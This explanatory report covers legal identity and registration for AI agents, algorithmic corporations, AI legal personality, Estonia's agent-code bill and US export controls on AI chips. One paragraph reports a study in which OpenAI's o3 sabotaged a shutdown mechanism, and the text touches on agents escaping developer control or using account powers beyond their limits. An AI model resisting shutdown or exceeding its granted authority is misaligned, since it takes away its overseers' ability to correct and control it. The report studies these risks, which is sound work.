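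If the firm closes, it will stay on the register, but nobody will be there to answer a claim. AULA allows an entry to list more than one person, so lawmakers could require a second person, such as the vendor, to take over responsibility or switch the agent off.

### Telling one AI from its copies

A register of AI agents is useful only if people can tell which agent each entry refers to. *How to Count AIs* divides this problem into "thin" identity, which links an AI's action to a responsible human, and "thick" identity, which distinguishes one AI agent from another, each with reasonably stable goals of its own.

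The article illustrates both with a story set in 2030. A man allows an AI agent to improve his home internet connection. The agent starts 17 copies of itself, consults a model from another company and sends out a group of cheap agents based on a third company's model. Three months later the FBI arrives, because his home network has been using a defence contractor's network. By then the cheap agents are gone, and the logs list another copy of the original agent that nobody recognises. A court might count one AI actor in this story or several dozen.

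Even the repair firm's simple errand could raise the same difficulties. Its agent might split into three copies, one for the server, one for the bank account and one for the brake pads, and each copy might use models from other companies. A copy could be the model alone, or could also include the firm's instructions and everything the original had learned. Over a year the vendor might replace the model and the firm might rewrite the instructions, until nothing of the original agent remained. Nobody can reliably read an AI's goals from its internal workings, so an observer has to infer them from behaviour, and copies that behave alike may still have different goals.

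Thin identity is enough to find the firm, but thick identity matters for deterring the AI itself, because a penalty has to fall on something that shares the wrongdoer's goals. In the article's example, the identical twins Anna and Betty are so alike that Anna always gets the blame. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. If both twins are content as long as either one gets what she wants, only punishing both will work. Similarly, deleting the copy that overspent on the server achieves little if the two remaining copies have the same aims.

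Some evidence suggests that AI models respond to information about their copies. Palisade Research, which studies risks from AI, found that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when the prompt told them that the machine held their only copy. The article infers that at least some models care about what happens to their copies. But o3 resisted less when the prompt asked it to let "the machine" be shut down instead of "yourself", so the results may partly reflect sensitivity to wording.

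### The A-corp

An A-corp, short for "algorithmic corporation", includes every AI that acts with the company's key, so no one needs to count the AIs. It can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Identifiable humans must own it, and a change of owner takes effect only once it is on the public record. AI systems alone can manage an A-corp, whereas the directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation must be human.

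Control of an A-corp depends on cryptographic keys. The owner gives a managing AI the master key, which can sign any action that the A-corp may lawfully take. The managing AI can then issue other AIs tokens limited by purpose, amount or time, and can revoke them. The law does not treat an action as the A-corp's unless it has a valid signature.

Suppose the repair firm's owner sets up an A-corp, puts $2,000 into it and gives its master key to a managing AI. The managing AI gives a copy of itself a token that allows it to rent servers for up to $100 a month. If the copy orders a $900 server, the provider checks the token and rejects the order because it exceeds the limit. But if the managing AI signs the order with the master key, the A-corp owes $900. The A-corp cannot argue that one of its AIs exceeded its authority, because the law does not recognise those AIs separately.

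The provider can recover the debt from the $2,000. The owner could lose that investment but normally nothing more. A court could make the owner pay personally if the A-corp had too little money for its activities, if the owner mixed its funds with personal ones, or if the owner used it for fraud. An owner who directly ordered wrongdoing would also be liable.

*How to Count AIs* argues that A-corps would develop thick identity without anyone having to inspect an AI's goals. Any AI needs money and computing power to achieve its goals, so an AI that controls an A-corp has reason to give broad powers only to AIs that share those goals. AIs with other goals might spend the money on something else, though the controlling AI can still employ them for limited tasks. A-corps that choose their managers badly will tend to waste their money and fail, so the survivors should behave more and more like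 single agents with consistent aims.

This is a plausible account of how companies learn, but each failed A-corp may leave unpaid creditors, and a later bankruptcy cannot undo a catastrophe. The argument also depends on managing AIs planning far enough ahead to protect the A-corp's money, which some models will do more than others.

State bans on AI personality might not prevent A-corps. North Dakota counts an organisation as a "person", and in Counsel Stack's copy of the code, "organisation" covers "any legal or commercial entity". Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise decentralised autonomous organisations, which software can govern in place of human managers. A Utah court would have to decide whether an A-corp is a company that uses AI or is itself an AI system under another name. The first reading seems more natural, because the rights belong to an entity with human owners. Linda Halsey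 sees a conflict between Idaho's ban and the legal personality of companies that AI operates, and argues for repeal in a 2024 article that Liebman cites.

If the owner dies, the A-corp survives and the owner's stake passes to someone else. Until the new owner takes charge, the managing AI can keep renting the server as long as the A-corp has money. Lawmakers could require the A-corp to stop making new contracts when it has no reachable owner.

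### An AI system that is itself a legal person

Hadfield thinks there is a reasonable chance that AI agents will eventually need the capacity to sue and be sued directly. Municipalities and voluntary organisations already had this capacity in the Roman Republic. Companies acquired it partly because tracing every transaction back to individual members was expensive, and partly because holding one member responsible for what another had unforeseeably done seemed unreasonable. A business that deals with thousands of agents may face the same difficulties.

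Hadfield regards this as a choice for lawmakers, subject to conditions. The agent would need assets or insurance to pay claims, and a public register would have to link it to its property and obligations. The law could also regulate its relationship with its user or developer, much as company law imposes duties on directors.

Under this design, the agent would rent the server in its own name and owe the $900 itself. If its insurance covered the debt, the provider might not need to involve the repair firm. But insurers would have to price the risk, and they may find overspending much easier to price than a cyberattack. If no insurer would cover a particular agent, it could not operate without enough assets of its own, so insurers would also help decide which agents can operate.

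Copying is a greater problem here than for an A-corp. If an insured agent makes ten copies of itself, the law must decide whether they share one policy and one bank balance, or whether each copy is a new person with no money. An A-corp avoids this question because the company owns the assets, however many AIs work for it.

Legislators do not have to grant every legal capacity at once. Liebman contrasts the orthodox theory, in which a legal person is anything that has rights or duties, with a "bundle" theory, in which legal personality is a cluster of separate rights and duties. Under the second, a state could let an AI agent be sued up to the limit of its insurance without also letting it own land. Utah's current law would probably rule out even this limited capacity, since it forbids recognising legal personality in AI in any form.

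### The case for contract and property rights

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, who wrote *How to Count AIs* with Yonathan Arbel, want AI systems to be able to use contracts and property, with A-corps holding the rights. Their argument is practical and does not depend on AI being conscious. Agents already make decisions that no human reviews, and nobody fully controls the mixture of training, instructions and circumstances that shapes their goals. If an agent has nothing of its own to lose, a court can punish only the humans around it. If it manages property that it needs, damages will make its goals harder to achieve, so it has a reason to obey the law even if it does not value doing so. Profitable contracts also give it a reason to keep its promises.

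The argument depends on agents responding to legal penalties. Salib, Goldstein and Arbel built an interactive simulation in which language models change their behaviour as the expected payoffs change. This shows that models can take a stated penalty into account, but it is weaker evidence that an agent weeks into a complicated task would notice a legal risk and give it enough weight.

They also expect A-corps to discourage AI systems from escaping their developers' control. A copied model needs a computer to run on, and a company that sells computing power would rather deal with an A-corp it can sue than with an anonymous program. But they do not think market pressure will be enough, and conclude that the law should eventually require agents that deal with the public to use A-corps, and require businesses to check that they do.

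One reply is that companies would use AI legal personality to escape liability. The Regulatory Review reports that the sponsor of Oklahoma's bill wanted to stop companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI". The concern is reasonable, because the repair firm's owner could give an A-corp $100, let it take large risks and keep any profit. A cloud provider could protect itself by asking for a deposit, but a stranger whom the agent harms has no chance to negotiate. Courts can sometimes reach the owner's personal assets, but only after litigation. Requiring minimum capital or insurance would protect strangers better. Salib, Goldstein and Arbel are also willing to drop limited liability if experience shows that owners should bear more of the liability.

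A lack of assets also weakens deterrence. Once an A-corp owes more than it owns, further fines take nothing from it, and its managing AI may prefer a reckless gamble to certain failure. Insurance compensates victims, but it also reduces what the AI stands to lose, unless the insurer raises the premium or withdraws cover after bad conduct.

Another worry is that humans would lose control, because an AI system that earns money and pays for its own computing power depends less on the person who started it. AI safety researchers usually treat the tendency of goal-seeking systems to acquire resources as a danger, whereas *How to Count AIs* treats their need for resources as a way to control them. These views can both be true, since courts can use property to influence an AI as long as they can find and seize its property, but their influence will weaken if AI-run companies come to control much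 of the economy or learn to hide their assets. The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has argued for banning algorithms from running businesses, on the grounds that such businesses would mostly be useful for crime.

The moral status of AI is also unsettled. The Regulatory Review cites a survey in which 582 AI researchers gave a median chance of 25 to 30 per cent that AI systems will have some form of inner experience within a decade. No current system is a strong candidate for consciousness under any leading theory. The state bans contain no expiry date or scientific review, and the article proposes that they lapse after ten years unless legislators renew them. That seems sensible for bills like Ohio's, which would declare in law that no AI system is conscious. It has less bearing on A-corps, since companies have legal personality although nobody thinks they feel anything. If AI systems could suffer,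 people might owe them protection whether or not the law allowed those systems to own a server.

### A company still needs a licence

Legal personality would not oblige anyone to give an AI system computing power, data or tools. In Hohfeld's terms, it would give the system the power to make contracts, but a contract also needs a willing provider. Ordinary companies already have legal personality, yet they cannot open a bank without a licence, use another firm's trademark without permission or buy certain private investments unless they qualify as accredited investors. *How to Count AIs* likewise expects sellers of computing power to choose their customers when dealing with A-corps.

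Legal personality might even add a step. When the repair firm's tool reads the firm's bank account, the firm is looking at its own records. If the agent were a separate legal person, or acted for an A-corp, the bank would be disclosing a customer's records to a third party. The firm would have to authorise the disclosure, and the bank would have reason to ask who the third party was and how it would use the records.

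## What must be registered and what the entry must say

A bank that wants to know who is behind an agent needs a record to consult, and lawmakers must decide what that record should describe. They could register the developer that trained a model, the model itself, or a deployed system (a product built on a model for a particular use). They could also register the agent that one person or firm uses, or each running copy of that agent.

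| Unit | In the bicycle-repair firm's case | What an authority can find out | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The company that trained the underlying model | Whom to question about safety practices | Who uses the model, and for what |
| Model | The version that the agent runs on | Known abilities, test results and training methods | The tools and instructions that vendors and users add |
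| Deployed system | The vendor's product for small businesses | Its intended purpose and who sells it | Individual customers, and uses the vendor did not intend |
| Agent | The firm's own agent, with its instructions and spending limits | Who is responsible for it and what it may do | Which copy acted |
| Running copy | The copy that rented the server on Tuesday morning | Which process sent a particular request | Little about that request, but the copy may be gone before anyone reads its entry |

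The best unit to register depends on the harm. If officials fear that a model could help someone build a weapon, they need to know about the model and its developer, and it hardly matters who uses it for ordinary purchases. A shop that an agent has not paid needs that agent's entry, because the developer may have millions of customers. Better training does not remove this need, since a shop can deal with a well-behaved agent and still not know whom it represents. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue that changing how agents behave is useful but not enough.

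The number of entries also matters. A state can track a handful of large developers by hand, but a register of running copies could grow by millions of entries daily, most of which would be useless by the end of the day.

### Registers of developers, systems and services

In November 2026, New York opened a portal to register frontier AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The Paypers reports that they must register by 1 January 2027, when the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law, takes effect. From then on, they must also publish safety frameworks, issue transparency reports on their models and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The portal gives DIGIT, a new state office, a list of companies to supervise. DIGIT will probably learn most of what it knows about their models from the frameworks and reports.

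The European Union's AI Act registers deployed systems, in a database that the European Commission runs and that is mostly public. The duty falls on the provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. Before putting the system on the market, the provider must register it if its purpose is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes screening job applicants and assessing whether people are creditworthy. The entry contains:

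- the provider's name and contact details
- the system's trade name and intended purpose
- a short description of the data it uses and how it works
- the member states where it is available
- its current status, such as on sale or recalled

Entries for systems used in policing, migration and border control go into a section closed to the public, and systems for critical infrastructure go on national registers instead. Public authorities that use a listed system must also register, but private deployers do not have to. An authority's entry links to the provider's, so the authority does not have to describe the system again.

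The EU's registration duty was due to start in August 2026, but amendments that took effect in July postponed it to 2 December 2027. The amendments also set a later date, 2 August 2028, for high-risk AI built into regulated products such as toys. That date does not affect the database, which covers only the listed uses.

China registers algorithms and the services that use them. Since March 2022 a company whose recommendation algorithm could shape public opinion or mobilise the public has had to file within ten working days of starting the service. The company submits its name, the type of algorithm, the field of use and its own assessment of the algorithm, and receives a number that it must display. It must report any change within ten working days. In August 2023 China extended this requirement to generative AI services with the same potential influence and required them to undergo a security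 assessment.

None of these registers would list the repair firm's agent. The firm does not develop frontier models or offer an AI service to the public, and ordering brake pads is not a high-risk use. The developer of the underlying model might have to register in New York, but that would not help a shop find the firm.

### Filing and approval

Applicants who file need only disclose facts, and the registrar can reject a form only if it is incomplete or false. If approval is required, the applicant or the AI system must also meet a standard, so the registrar can refuse someone who has answered every question truthfully.

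In practice, Chinese officials test a chatbot's answers before the public can use it, so what China calls a filing for generative AI works much like a licence. Registration in the EU database is a true filing, although the provider must first have the system assessed against the Act's requirements. For most listed uses, the provider does this assessment itself.

The registry for large AI models that Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly proposed in 2023 is a good example of filing. Because it would require only disclosure, officials could run it before a reliable test for dangerous abilities existed, and the disclosures might help them develop one. But a developer could comply fully by truthfully reporting that its model can break into banks' computer systems, and officials would need another law to stop the release.

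Approval takes too long to suit individual agents. A user may set up an agent in the morning and delete it in the afternoon, before an examiner could look at it. It would be more practical to approve the vendor's product once, if it needs approval at all, and let each customer file an entry for its own agent in a few seconds.

Legislators can also encourage testing without making registration depend on it. Under the AI AGENT Act, a bill in the US Senate, certification by a recognised body would create a rebuttable presumption of compliance, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). A court would assume that the certificate holder had complied unless someone proved otherwise. Illinois has instead made testing compulsory. Its frontier AI law, which takes effect at the start of 2027, requires independent audits of safety compliance, according to The Paypers.

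### Werbach's three levels of registration

In *Agents, Inc*, Werbach (2026) proposes a voluntary register of agents that would attract people with legal benefits. He argues that contract and tort law cannot work until someone can identify the responsible party, trace what caused the harm, establish what authority the agent had and find money for compensation.

Basic registration would give the agent a unique identifier, making it visible to the legal system. Standard registration would make the agent a "legal-governance object" with defined attributes and give the registrant certain legal protections. Werbach borrows limited liability from company law as an incentive, and would let courts lift the limit as a last resort. If the repair firm had this protection and its agent ran up a $900 server bill, the firm might lose only what it had set aside for the agent.

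Full registration would require the firm to post a surety bond, which guarantees that money is available for claims. A program called a smart contract would hold the bond and could release the funds automatically when set conditions are met. To govern disputes, the firm would also adopt a Ricardian contract, a legal agreement that both people and software can read. Werbach expects the records to help insurers price the risk of agents, and expects insurance to give more people a reason to register.

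If registering at the standard level limited a firm's liability, the firm could stop at that level, post no bond and leave the cloud provider with the loss. Lawmakers could avoid this by limiting liability only for registrants who have posted a bond or bought insurance. A voluntary register will also mostly attract honest users, so it cannot do much about people who want to stay hidden.

### Estonia's agent code

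Estonia has come closer than most countries to a state register of agents. In June 2026 its prime minister, Kristen Michal, announced a plan to create digital identities for agents that act for people and companies. According to the Government of Estonia's *Prime Minister Michal*, users would no longer have to give an AI assistant access to all of their rights, services and data. They could restrict it to viewing records, for example, or to making payments up to a limit.

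Michal had presented these identities as personal identification codes, which Estonia issues to people, and lawyers objected. One of them wrote that agents "need collars, not passports." By September the government had changed its plans. ERR News' *AI agents will not get Estonian ID codes* quotes Anni Lehari, who leads a state project on agents in public services, as saying that agents would not receive personal codes and that the original announcement had been a communications tactic. The person would remain responsible for whatever the agent did.

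Estonia's bill would amend the Public Information Act so that people could register an extra "agent code" for themselves. A central database would show which agent was acting for whom. The first plan also let companies register and let one person have several agents, but the economic affairs minister, Liina Vahtras, has narrowed it to private individuals with one agent each, according to ERR News' *Experts consider Estonia's plan to register AI agents dangerous*.

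An Estonian repair firm that is a company could not use this scheme. Its owner could register an agent personally, but the code would then lead to her instead of the company whose money the agent was spending, so a shop might sue the wrong party.

Registration would not give anyone a right of access either. Vahtras says the bill creates no obligation for any individual or service provider, so a bank could ignore the code. People could also carry on as they do now. One Estonian e-resident, for example, says he uses Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to manage his bank accounts and deal with the tax authority, and only occasionally types in a security code himself.

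The most detailed criticism came from Cybernetica, a company that helped build Estonia's digital government. It submitted 11 pages of comments and called the bill dangerous in its current form. Its development manager, Arne Ansper, argues in ERR's *Cybernetica arendusjuht* that registering an agent achieves nothing unless the agent also has its own secure means of authentication. Suppose the owner has one account with full powers and another with limited powers for her agent, and her ID card opens both. When the agent logs in with the card, the system cannot determine which account the agent should use. The agent could therefore use the account with full powers, and Ansper expects this to happen eventually.

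A separate credential for the agent would prevent this, but it would have to be as secure as an Estonian ID card. A person with a hundred agents on different tasks would also need a hundred credentials. Ansper adds that the technology being developed for the EU's digital identity wallet might make the proposed register unnecessary.

Vahtras replied that technical work was going on in parallel and that she wanted the law ready so that it would not hold up the technology. If separate credentials proved too difficult or expensive, she said, the unused law would do no harm and cost the state very little. That is a fair answer to the complaint about cost, but it does not answer Ansper's main point, because a code alone proves nothing about the program that sends it. Until the agent has a credential, another program could copy the code and pose as the owner's agent.

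The Estonian Association of Information Technology and Telecommunications objected that the bill left it unclear who is responsible when an agent submits data for a business. The consultation lasted only 12 days, according to Äripäev's *Vahtras tahab AI-agentide eelnõuga kiiresti edasi liikuda, kriitikud tõmbavad pidurit* (2026). ERR News found that no ministry had approved the bill by the deadline, though the Government Office had. *Estonia's Code for AI* (Teige, 2026) reports that the cabinet nevertheless approved it on 12 November. Parliament must pass the bill before anyone can register a code under it.

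### One register or many

Estonia plans a single central database, but Ansper thinks each organisation could handle agents locally. The repair firm's bank, for instance, could give the firm's agent a restricted account and keep the only record of it. This would work well for the bank and the firm, which already know each other, but it would do little to help a stranger whom the agent harms, because the stranger would not know which organisation to ask.

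A shared system could have several operators. *Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) proposes one modelled on internet domain names. A governance authority would set the rules, and registry operators would keep the databases and prevent duplicate identities. Registrars would deal with applicants, check evidence from the agent's hardware, and then issue tokens that websites could verify with existing software. The proposal is one person's draft, last updated in October 2026, and no standards body has adopted it. Its division of work is still useful because a victim could start from an identifier and follow it to the right registrar without searching every database.

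### A sample entry for the repair firm

Hadfield and colleagues suggest that each agent should have a profile with some standard contents, including a "bill of materials" that lists the agent's provider, its underlying models and the tests they have undergone. The profile would also identify the principal, what the agent may do and who authorised it, with further fields for particular industries.

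*Reason Reserve / Aruait*, from Estonia's Information System Authority (RIA), distinguishes between reading information, taking an action, and obtaining a person's approval or signature. Permission to read a record should not imply permission to change it, and permission to carry out a task does not determine who must sign.

The following entry combines these ideas for the repair firm. The details are invented.

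| Field | Sample content | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | A different code for each business the agent deals with | That business |
| Principal | The repair firm, with its company number | The registry; others with the firm's consent or a court order |
| Deployer | The repair firm | As for the principal |
| Address for legal papers | The firm's workshop | As for the principal |
| Substitute contact | The agent's vendor, if the firm cannot be reached | As for the principal |
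| Product | Vendor's name; version 3.2 | Any business that deals with the agent |
| Model | Developer's name; model version and date | Any business that deals with the agent |
| Tests | Vendor's test of spending limits, November 2026 | Any business that deals with the agent |
| May read | Balance and transactions of one bank account | The bank |
| May do | Rent servers for up to $100 a month in total; order stock for up to $300 a month | The cloud provider and the shop, as a yes-or-no answer about a particular order |
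| Needs a person's approval | Any contract longer than a month; any signature | The business concerned |
| Authority given by | The firm's director, 1 December 2026 | The business concerned |
| Copies | Up to three at once, each with its own number and credential | The business concerned |
| Expiry | 31 May 2027 | Any business that deals with the agent |

Before accepting this entry, even a registry that approves nothing has to check that the repair firm agreed to be named. Otherwise a fraudster could register an agent under the firm's name and leave the firm to deal with the creditors. The registry should also confirm that the person who signed for the firm had the power to do so.

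The separate codes, which Hadfield and colleagues call pairwise pseudonymous identifiers, protect the firm's privacy. Because the bank and the shop see different codes, they cannot easily combine their records to follow everything the agent does. The registry can still link each code to the firm, and a neutral third party could hold the most sensitive details until a court ordered their release.

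Spending limits need similar care, because a shop that knew the agent could spend $300 might raise its prices to match. The shop only needs to know whether the firm has authorised the order it has received. Hadfield and colleagues describe a scheme in which a business could query one part of the profile without seeing the rest.

### When the entry goes out of date

Suppose the vendor replaces the underlying model on 10 January, and two days later the agent orders a $900 server. The firm may not know about the change, and its entry still names the old model and cites a test that was never run on the new one. An investigator who relied on the entry would examine the wrong model. A better entry would link to a record where the vendor logs the date of each new version. One update by the vendor would then correct the entries of all its customers.

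A security fix probably should not require new consent, but an update that gives the model new abilities might, because the firm's original limits could become inadequate. China allows ten working days for reporting changes, which would be too long here because an agent could place thousands of orders in that time. Hadfield and colleagues propose that developers publish "model deployment cards", perhaps every quarter, on how their models behave after release. These could show that a new version exceeds its instructions more often, but possibly not until months after the firm had started using it.

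Copies of an agent can together exceed its spending limit even if every field in the entry is correct. If the agent makes two copies of itself and each of the three rents a $100 server, each stays within a $100 limit but the firm owes $300. The sample entry therefore sets the limit "in total", but a register cannot enforce a total by itself. Another system has to add up the spending, as Stripe does when it applies its default cap for each provider in its arrangement with Cloudflare.

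If a firm runs three copies of an AI agent, giving each copy its own number and credentials would show which one placed an order and let the firm disable that copy without stopping the others. It would not settle whether the copies count as one AI or three. A central entry for each copy would be pointless if the copies last only milliseconds. The deployer could instead keep a log that links every copy to the registered agent, and the register could state who holds the log.

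A change of deployer is harder to notice, because the software may stay the same. Suppose the repair firm hires an accountant to run the agent. The identifier and credentials still work, but the entry still lists the firm as deployer. A cloud provider that urgently needs to stop the agent will therefore contact someone who no longer controls it. A sale of the firm's business could be worse, since the buyer might receive an agent that can still read the seller's bank account.

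A change of deployer or principal should require a new entry that both the old and the new party confirm. Until they do, the law could keep the old party responsible to outsiders for what the agent does. When a business is sold, the seller is best placed to report the sale, though this rule may seem harsh on a seller who has already handed over the business.

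## Setting conditions on computing power

Governments have controlled exports of advanced chips for years, so the conditions on computing power are more detailed than those on websites or tools. Most apply only to very large users. The export rules below would not affect the bicycle-repair firm's stock-keeping program, which runs on an ordinary server with no AI chips. They matter to companies that train AI models or run them for many customers, and the company that runs the model behind the firm's agent may be one of these.

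### Three points at which someone can refuse

A chip maker sells its chips, usually built into servers. A data centre installs and runs them, and a cloud provider rents out time on them. The same company often runs the servers and rents them out, and some customers rent capacity only to sublet it.

| Point of control | Who can refuse | What they can easily find out | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
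| Sale of chips | The chip maker or server seller; the government, if the sale needs an export licence | How many chips go to which buyer | Who uses the chips after delivery |
| Operation of a data centre | The operator; the government, if a change of use needs a licence; local planners | How much capacity each customer has | Work that a customer does for someone else |
| Rental through the cloud | The cloud provider or reseller; the company that handles the payment | Who pays, for how long, and where they log in from | The purpose of the work, and whether the customer is a front |

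Sales are the easiest of these to control, because only a few companies make the most advanced chips and each shipment is a physical object. But the seller has to decide based on what it knows at the time, and can rarely recover a chip afterwards. A cloud provider knows less about the hardware's history but can close an account within minutes.

An export licence, like other licences, leaves the seller free to refuse the order. State right-to-compute laws do not help a buyer refused by a private seller.

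### A customer check, step by step

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers check the identity of their foreign customers. Its proposal is still a useful guide to what a know-your-customer check involves. Suppose that a software company in Singapore wants to rent 500 AI chips from an American provider, and that an investor in Shanghai owns 30 per cent of the company. Under the proposal, the check would have gone roughly as follows:

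1. The provider collects the company's name, address, country of registration, contact details and means of payment. It also asks for the beneficial owners, meaning people who hold at least 25 per cent of the company or exercise substantial control over it. The Shanghai investor is one of them.
2. The provider works out whether the customer is foreign. If the company and all its beneficial owners were American, the check would end here.
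3. The provider verifies the answers, for example against passports and company registers, following a written procedure.
4. If it cannot verify them, it refuses the account, or restricts or closes one that is already open.
5. It records the network addresses from which the customer logs in, and keeps its records for two years after the account closes.
6. If the customer trains a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks, the provider reports this to the Commerce Department within 15 days.

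Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have had to run the same checks. The department could also have barred or restricted accounts from particular countries or people.

An AI agent could fill in the form, but the provider would still be checking the company behind the agent. That is the right check for establishing who is responsible for the account. It works less well against a thief who uses a verified customer's credentials, because the provider then has accurate records about the wrong person. It also reveals little about how the customer will use the chips. The Singapore company's bill would look the same whether it used them for its own software or to train a model for the investor.

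The department took comments until the end of April 2024 but is not known to have issued a final rule. The proposal rested on two presidential orders. President Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI in January 2025, which removed the basis for requiring reports on large training runs. The other order, on identity checks, which Trump had signed in January 2021, remained in force. American providers still have to avoid customers under sanctions, and many check identity to prevent fraud, but the detailed federal procedure never became mandatory.

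### Selling chips to China

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides on licences to export AI chips. Until January 2026, it presumed it would refuse licences to export advanced chips to China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for chips below two limits.

To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. TPP is the chip's peak speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 qualifies with a TPP of about 15,800, and AMD's MI325X narrowly qualifies with about 20,900. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000 and does not qualify.

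The exporter must show that the sale will not delay orders from American customers. For each chip product, the total processing power it ships to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it has shipped for use in the United States. Before each shipment, an independent American laboratory must test a sample to confirm that the chips perform as the exporter described.

Several conditions concern people who will never touch the chips but may rent them:

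- The exporter must give BIS a list of intended remote users who are based in, or have an ultimate parent based in, Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela.
- It must describe how the buyer will check customers so that military, weapons-related and blacklisted users cannot get in remotely.
- A buyer that rents out the chips may not pass on the weights of a model trained on them (the numbers a model learns in training) to a user the licence application did not disclose, unless BIS agrees.
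- Nor may it let a prohibited user reach such a model remotely.

The last condition still applies to the model after training, so an agent built on the model could not lawfully serve a Chinese military user even if the agent ran on other hardware.

For a cloud company in Shanghai, the list of remote users would cover nearly all the customers it expected to serve with the chips. The company might not want an American supplier to see those names. The list would also go out of date quickly, since the exporter draws it up for the licence application and a cloud company gains customers all the time. BIS could make updating the list a condition of each licence.

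The outside testing laboratory must be independent. It may not have a financial stake in anyone involved in the sale, and BIS can disqualify it at any time and for any reason. But the laboratory tests only the hardware. The rule does not require an outsider to test the buyer's checks on its customers, although a weak check could do more damage than a chip that runs slightly faster than advertised. BIS commits to confirming the exporter's statements "using any methods it deems appropriate", so the agency decides how closely to supervise.

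### Renting out chips in other countries

A Chinese company that could not buy the most advanced chips could still rent them abroad. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), a commentary by lawyers, describes how demand for AI chips fell in China and rose in neighbouring countries, where data centres offered computing power to Chinese customers. In May 2025 BIS published guidance on this practice that stopped short of a general ban. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, suppliers were to treat the training of models for Chinese companies as a warning sign of possible military or weapons use.

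On 16 November 2026 BIS released a much stricter rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect on 19 November, before the agency had considered public comments. Comments are due by 19 January 2027.

The rule applies to computing power for companies that are based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in Macau or any of 22 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre abroad if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, these companies with more than 12 million TPP of computing power in total. The National Law Review calculates that 758 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, or 334 B200s, would exceed the threshold.

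BIS adds customers together, so ten small Chinese firms that each rent 80 H100s from one data centre would put the data centre over the limit, although no single firm comes close. The agency also adds up capacity across "linked data centres", which share work over a network as if they were one.

Identifying the users is a job for several companies along the chain.

| Party | What it must do |
|---|---|
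| Seller of chips or servers | Obtain information about the data centre's customer checks; apply for a licence if it knows that use will exceed the threshold; warn the buyer that a later change of use may need one |
| Data centre operator | Check who owns or controls its customers; keep track of their combined capacity; obtain a licence before a change of use takes it over the threshold |
| Reseller or other intermediary | Give the operator enough information about its own customers, since indirect access counts too |

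A seller counts as knowing of a violation if it is aware that one is highly probable, so it cannot protect itself by asking no questions. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS presumes that the seller knows of a violation if a data centre will not or cannot provide enough information about its customers. The seller has to resolve the doubt before going ahead.

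The duty can also extend beyond the data centre's own customers. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a licence may be necessary when a permitted customer uses the computing power to train models for a Chinese company, or supplies models to one. In the earlier example, the investor's 30 per cent stake would not by itself mean that the Singapore company's ultimate parent is based in Shanghai. But an operator would have to investigate the stake and check whether the investor controls the company in some other way. If the company trained a model for a firm in Shanghai, its capacity could count towards the threshold regardless of who owned the company.

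Data centres that were already providing a "significant" amount of computing power to such companies must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, to continue. The rule does not define "significant", but A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) suggests that it probably includes anything above 12 million TPP. An operator close to that figure would be wise to apply early, because an application still under review at the deadline might not be enough.

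### Which countries need a licence, and who is exempt

BIS now requires a licence to export chips to some destinations, whatever the chips are for. It added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to these destinations because it sees a high risk that chips sent there will end up with prohibited users.

| Destination | When a supplier needs a licence | How BIS reviews the application |
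|---|---|---|
| China and Macau | Always, for these chips | Case by case for exports from the United States that meet the January conditions; otherwise it presumes refusal |
| Other countries under US arms embargoes, such as Russia and Iran | Generally, for these chips | It presumes refusal |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | Unless the recipient is based in the United States or has an American ultimate parent, and the supplier files monthly reports | Case by case |
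| United Arab Emirates | Unless only preapproved organisations take part | It presumes approval |
| Most other countries on two older US control lists | Generally, for these chips | It presumes approval |
| All remaining foreign countries | If the data centre will exceed the 12 million TPP threshold | Case by case |

Suppose a Malaysian company orders 200 Nvidia H200 chips to analyse scans for local hospitals. Its supplier needs a licence, even though no Chinese customer is involved and the order is far below the threshold. An American-owned data centre in Malaysia could receive the same chips without a licence, as long as the supplier reported the sale. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists what each monthly report must contain, including the parties and their ultimate parents, any additional end users, and the number and type of chips.

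The threshold itself applies whether or not a data centre is American-owned. Either data centre would need a licence to rent 758 H200s to Chinese companies.

The main exception to the threshold is for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content to users. The supplier must report the arrangement to BIS, and the computing power must serve no other purpose. An online shop's system for suggesting brake pads could qualify. The exception excludes systems that generate text or software, so a shopping agent would not qualify, and running one on the same rented chips would end the exception for all of those chips.

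According to *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, the new threshold also does not cover data centres inside the United States, because nobody has exported their chips. A Chinese company might therefore need no licence under this rule to rent 1,000 chips in Texas, while the same rental in Thailand would require one. The 2024 proposal would have applied to the Texas provider, but would only have required the provider to identify the customer.

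### Whether BIS can regulate a rental

For many years BIS advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider sends no goods, software or technology to the customer. The November rule regulates how the chips are used, so it does not directly contradict that advice. If a data centre in Thailand starts renting chips to Chinese companies above the threshold, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within Thailand, a type of transfer it already licenses. WilmerHale considers it unclear whether the law gives BIS authority for every part of the rule.

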